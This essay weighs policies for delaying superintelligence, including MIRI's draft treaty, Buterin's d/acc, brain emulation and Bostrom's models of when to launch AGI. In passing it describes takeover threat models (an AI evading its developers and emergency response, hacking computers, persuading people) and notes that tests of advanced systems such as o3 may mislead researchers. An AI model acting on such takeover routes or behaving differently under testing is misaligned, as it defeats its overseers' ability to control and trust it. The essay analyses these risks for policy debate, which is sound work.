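Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race by treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty that the institute's technical governance team published in November 2025. The treaty would forbid training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times as many. Training runs above 10^22 operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would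 have to move them to monitored sites. The draft permits narrow AI for medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, so some of the research that transhumanists care about most could continue.

The United States and China would run the system together and try to persuade other countries to join. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes against a country that kept trying to build superintelligence. According to Mindplex Magazine, Yudkowsky said in the January 2026 debate that he would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if that required a conventional war.

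Computing limits become less effective as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The draft therefore lets officials lower the limits, and it bans research into much more efficient training. Governments would have to police research as well as chips. MIRI cites as one precedent the American law that made nuclear weapons research secret from the moment anyone did it. Transhumanists who share Max More's distrust of regulators will find this hard to accept. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the draft a starting point. They say they are not policy experts, and they do not expect governments to adopt it soon.

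The treaty is meant to buy time, "potentially decades" according to the full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that monitoring cannot last forever and that humanity will need another way out.

The authors' main hope is to make people smarter. They argue that, at present, a researcher's belief that he has solved alignment is poor evidence that he has. They want researchers intelligent enough to know when they are wrong, and they do not trust AI to do the work instead. This is a thoroughly transhumanist plan. But if it relies on changing genes, it will take about a generation, because the children have to grow up. People of unprecedented intelligence might also be dangerous, since they would still have human ambition and desire for status. However, unlike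 a new kind of machine, they would have human brains and grow up among other people.

### Several layers of defense

In a 2020 paper, *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Anders Sandberg, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Max Daniel divided protection against extinction into layers of prevention, response and resilience. The chance of extinction is then the chance that a catastrophe starts, times the chance that it then becomes global, times the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. If each of these is 10%, the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, and halving any one of them halves it.

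The later layers may offer much less protection against an AI. An AI that gets past its developers can probably get past the emergency response too. If it has a 10% chance of getting past the first layer and a 90% chance of getting past each of the other two, the total risk is about 8%. A remote shelter could save people from a pandemic, but would do little against an AI taking over the whole planet. Yudkowsky thinks all the layers would fail together against a superintelligence.

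In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky said he would settle for a powerful AGI that did a crucial job with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people, though he thinks nobody can offer even that. This is not quite the "all-or-nothing" demand for perfection that, according to Mindplex Magazine, the other debaters contrasted with layered safety. Sandberg's layers are more useful against weaker AIs, whose failures developers can learn from. They might learn enough in time, provided the weaker systems fail in the same ways as the stronger ones.

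### Buterin's bet on defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make the world harder to attack. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he shares the e/acc movement's impatience with slow drug approval but asks which technologies people should speed up. His model is Switzerland, where mountains helped a decentralized democracy survive among stronger neighbors. Good air filters, fast open-source vaccines and secure computers could protect people in the same way without giving anyone much power over them. He calls the program d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

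His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), applies this to an AI takeover. An AI might hack computers, release a plague or talk people into trusting it, and we can build defenses against each of these. But Buterin took seriously the objection that superintelligence might arrive before the defenses did, so he added two ways to slow AI down. One is legal liability, which he would extend beyond users and developers to the owners of any equipment an AI hijacks. This would give every hospital and power company a reason to improve its security.

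If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorization every week. Each signature would cover all the chips or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its army. Buterin admits that liability and the chip controls are both stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

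The d/acc plan depends on defense staying ahead of attack, which may not happen. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, worries about "recipes for ruin," technologies that could destroy civilization and are easy to make once someone knows how. If they exist, the only protection may be for nobody to find them, and d/acc offers no way to ensure that.

Decentralization may not last either. Buterin told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that AIs' relative power stays the same if they all grow exponentially, but that a small lead widens if growth is faster than exponential. For example, if each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, one that starts 10% ahead will be eleven times as capable as its rival by the time the rival has grown tenfold.

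### Democratic control

James Hughes has more faith in government than Buterin does. He and Nick Bostrom founded the IEET in 2004, the year Hughes published *Citizen Cyborg*. In the book, Hughes defends people's freedom to enhance their bodies and minds, but argues that public agencies should check that the methods are safe and that public health care should offer them to everyone. Supporters call this position technoprogressive. Hughes has also called for international regulation of technologies that could cause a global catastrophe, and for a basic income to share the gains from automation.

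This answers the question of who will get the longer lives and better minds, which the treaty and d/acc mostly leave open. It includes less on how to control a superintelligence, and if a superintelligence killed everyone, no one would be left to share its benefits. Regulators also tend to write rules for current technology. Buterin gives the example of a 2024 California bill that covered models costing over $100 million to train. He notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million.

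Voters might well choose to wait. Buterin ran nine polls on Twitter asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by a decade or let a single group monopolize it, with a different kind of group in each poll. Delay won all nine. Nielsen points out, though, that people who follow a founder of Ethereum are unusually likely to distrust central control.

### Whole brain emulation

Buterin hopes people will eventually connect their brains to AI closely enough to take part in every decision. Yudkowsky doubts that merging with AI would make people safe. Whole brain emulation would not require joining two kinds of mind, because the superintelligence, or at least its first version, would be a person running on a computer.

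*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the work into scanning, modeling and simulation. First, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes, which would destroy the original. Software would then follow each nerve cell from slice to slice, find its connections, and estimate from their appearance how strong they are and how they behave. Finally, a computer would simulate all the cells together, along with a body and surroundings for the person to live in.

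The plan assumes that a simulation can use averages below some level of detail, but nobody knows where that level is. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10^18 operations per second if it is enough to model the electrical spikes that nerve cells send each other, and about 10^25, or ten million times as many, if the simulation must also include the cells' chemistry.

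An emulation might be safer than a newly designed AI because it would start with human goals. Its makers could choose someone with a long record of decency and ask friends whether the copy still seemed like the same person. The emulation might also find it hard to redesign itself, since the brain did not evolve to be easy to edit. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on LessWrong, considers the hope that emulations could provide much more trusted human thinking during a critical period. A thousand copies of a good alignment researcher, each running a thousand times faster than a human, could do a million years of work in one year.

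But decent people can change when they gain power, and nobody has ever had the power to copy himself. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes what might happen if emulations, or "ems," entered an ordinary competitive economy. Employers would make many copies of the few hundred most productive people. Because they could always make another worker, wages would fall to roughly the cost of running one. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human, the economy would double every month or so, and the era might end in a year or two. Ordinary people who had investments would live on them. Many transhumanists hope to be uploaded, but most of them would not be productive enough for employers in Hanson's economy to copy.

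Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warns that research on brain emulation might never get as far as emulating a person. Scientists who worked out how part of the brain learns could use the method in an AI without copying anyone's memories or motives. Such brain-like AI could be more dangerous than an AI built on other principles, because its makers would have borrowed a mechanism they only partly understood. Even if emulation succeeded, somebody would probably build a different kind of superintelligence later, so humanity would have to survive two transitions. Companies have since made great progress in AI without copying the brain closely, so brain research now seems less likely to set off the race. Such research could still speed up the race, for instance by revealing how people learn from so few examples.

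Emulation itself is a long way off. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single nerve cells, and the lack of such data now limits the field more than hardware or algorithms do. Emulating brains of under a million cells, such as those of fruit flies and bees, may be possible in a decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many cells as a fly's. By the report's estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

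Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that imaging a mouse brain to map its connections would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Having people check the computer's tracing of those connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many nerve cells. At the same cost per cell, the checking alone would cost at least $8 trillion, and finishing the images in five years would take about 25,000 microscopes.

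The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away," while Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. AI could make emulation much cheaper, mainly by taking over the checking. But an AI that could do most of the remaining research might already be the kind of system that emulation was meant to precede.

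So emulation probably cannot come first unless governments hold AI back for decades, which is about as long as MIRI's treaty might last. The treaty's inspectors would then have to let neuroscientists map the brain while stopping anyone from using the same maps to build brain-like AI.

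## What delay costs and what it buys

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, holding AI back for decades would let that many people die each day of the delay. Goertzel and More both make this argument, which sharply divides people who hope to escape death.

The figure is close to an upper limit. It is lower if many people would never get the treatments, or if ordinary medicine would have found them anyway. A slow rollout of cures would not reduce it, because a day's delay at the start also puts off every later stage by a day. But delay can also save lives if developers use the time to make AI less likely to kill everyone.

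### Possible people and living people

Nick Bostrom has written about this trade-off twice. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with the possible lives of people who do not exist yet. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars. If 10^10 people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. This seems to be a reason to move as fast as possible.

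Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that safety should come before speed despite almost any delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, and Bostrom reckoned that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. His argument assumes the impersonal view, on which the lives of possible future people count too.

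In the same paper, Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view, on which what matters is how choices affect people who exist now. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, by about 40 years on average. But some people now living might survive to enjoy a spacefaring civilization, and they would gain enormously from it. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. Humanity's survival does them no good if they die of old age first, so someone who holds this view has to weigh speed against safety, though Bostrom did not calculate how.

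### Now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest model has only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying before AGI and m1 the chance after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. With a constant yearly chance of dying, life expectancy is 1/m, so never launching is worth q0/m0, and a launch that kills everyone with probability x is worth (1 − x)·q1/m1. Launching is better if x is below 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

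Bostrom assumes that the average living person has another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, the highest acceptable risk that superintelligence kills everyone is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If AI added only 20 years, that limit would be 33.3%.

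A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that its formula would equally justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that he never meant it to show that such a risk is acceptable.

### How long to wait

Waiting makes sense if safety research is making a launch less dangerous. Suppose the risk of catastrophe, P, falls at a continuous rate λ. Another year of waiting then lowers it by about λP. During that year each person has a chance m0 of dying, but this only costs them a long life if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m0(1 − P). They also get to live the year itself. Since a successful launch is worth 1/m1 years, one year is worth m1 on the same scale. The time to launch is when the gain from waiting has shrunk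 to the size of the loss:

λP + m1 = m0(1 − P), so P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + λ)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, λ is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. A starting risk of 5% is already lower than that, so the model recommends launching at once. A starting risk of 20% takes 8.1 months to fall to 18.6%, and one of 50% takes 9.4 years. These are some of Bostrom's results:

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
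|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Slow progress on safety can be a reason to launch sooner, because waiting then reduces the risk so little. But someone can accept all of Bostrom's premises and still want a treaty that lasts for decades if they think, as Yudkowsky does, that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

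The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. Discounting each future year of life by 3% adds 0.03 to the bottom of the fraction, which lowers the risk at launch to about 15%. The wait grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years for one of 50%. People wait longer because discounting makes a long life after AGI less valuable today, so that a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. The limit in the now-or-never model drops from 97% to about 44%. If life after AGI is twice as good, the waits shorten again, to nothing for a starting risk of 20% and to 6.7 years for one of 50%.

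Bostrom's less obvious assumption of a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year matters more. In a world of 8.2 billion people, it would mean about 560,000 deaths a day. The real number is 170,000, because most people will die when they are old. If the risk of a failed launch is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, one day of safety research saves about 470,000 lives in expectation. That roughly equals the model's daily deaths, leaving out people whom a failed launch would have killed anyway, but it is nearly three times the real daily deaths. With the real death rate, about 0.76% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. Starting from 20%, that takes roughly a decade, compared with eight months under Bostrom's rate.

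The best time to launch also depends on a person's age. A healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying is already as low as Bostrom expects it to be after AGI, so they have nothing to gain from hurrying for now, as long as safety keeps improving. For someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the best time to launch under the same formula is when the risk is 48%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

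### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the more elaborate models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, then at 5% and finally at 2%. The best pause before deployment is about nine months if the starting risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If developers could also choose when AGI arrives, they would do best in both cases to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

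Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to AGI quickly and then taking time over putting it to full use. He adds that the length of the pause should depend on test results.

This advice depends heavily on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes but has not measured. Tests of an advanced system may also mislead researchers, as the o3 experiments suggest. And the pause would come just when AGI is most valuable to whoever has it and competitors are closest behind.

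Bostrom warns that pauses can backfire. One that comes too early may use up the public's patience, and one that exempts the military may push AI into secret weapons programs. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may leap forward when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. A critic in the comments replied that most of these scenarios describe failed pauses, and that a pause which also stopped progress in chips and algorithms would avoid the leap. The objection is fair, but someone who calls for a pause cannot be sure of getting one that avoids these failures.

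### What the calculation leaves out

Most of Bostrom's critics object that he counts only the interests of people alive now. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one view in a "moral parliament" and thinks philosophers should work out the implications of each view separately, as he had done with the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also said that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

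Even a little concern for future people justifies a longer wait. Another reader, who reproduced Bostrom's table of waiting times apart from one misprint, asked how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait increases from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

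Jan Kulveit, another commenter, pointed out that living people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves; they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children is offset by concern for aging parents, and that a wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. The second part is weak, because if people alive today want humanity to outlast them, extinction thwarts that wish, and any person-affecting view that gives weight to people's wishes has to count that. It is less certain how much they want this. One of Bostrom's defenders cited research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked directly did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

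Other readers asked why Bostrom had estimated safety progress in such detail and said so little about ending aging without superintelligence. His paper says that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, it could make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, and they would run a lower risk of dying in that time than they now run in ten years. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough. In the comments he said that longevity research had been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Someone who expects to be revived through cryonics also loses much less by waiting. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that cryonics already preserves people well enough to revive them, but he expected few to sign up.

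In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences, says he thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Just as a surgeon normally asks for the patient's consent, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, but he told a critic who made a similar point that studying the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who ought to make it. A long ban would need consent too, since some old people who would have accepted the risk will die under it, but a majority that regrets a ban can lift it.

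### How fast is safety improving?

The recommended delay in the table depends heavily on how fast research reduces the risk, a rate nobody has measured. For a starting risk of 50%, the advice is to launch now if research removes 1% of the risk each year, and to wait 9.4 years if it removes 10%.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If many alignment problems are like these, safety research could speed up along with AI.

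But researchers also have to decide which problems and methods are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, published the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

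So AI may help most with failures that people can already define and measure. Yudkowsky mainly worries about a failure that appears only when an AI is strong enough to take over, and removing ten known faults from small models might hardly change that risk. Neither study justifies choosing one row of the table over another.

### What a real delay buys

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still argues in the essay that companies must slow down.

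In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In his statement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

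The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, modeled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years. If that estimate of two to three days is right, people who want to hurry would attribute at most about half a million deaths to Anthropic's delay. The delay also gives the rest of the world almost no extra time, so its value depends on how much safer six weeks of work make this one model.

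Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added such waits to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei proposes for the industry delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

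Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A lead of a few months is therefore too short for a pause of 1.3 years. Longer delays need cooperation. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, said that the tools for slowing the whole field did not yet exist and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them.

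The AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious proposal that month, "AI 2040: Plan A," a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for a slowdown that countries can verify, with companies sharing everything except their models' weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers," and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the abundance.

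At the present rate, about 620 million people, or 7.6% of everyone alive, would die during a ten-year delay. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a delay that lowered the risk of extinction by about eight percentage points would save more people alive today than it lost. A smaller reduction would be enough if the risk was high to begin with. Removing 10% of the remaining risk each year for a decade would cut a 20% risk to 7%, a larger drop than the eight points needed.

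In Bostrom's table, a ten-year delay is about right if the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by 10% a year. If the risk starts at 20%, ten years is far too long, unless the calculation uses the real death rate or gives some weight to future generations. If research could halve the risk every year, nobody would need to wait more than five years. The death toll might be well below 620 million, because Plan A delays only superintelligence, and less powerful AI could keep improving medicine during the delay.
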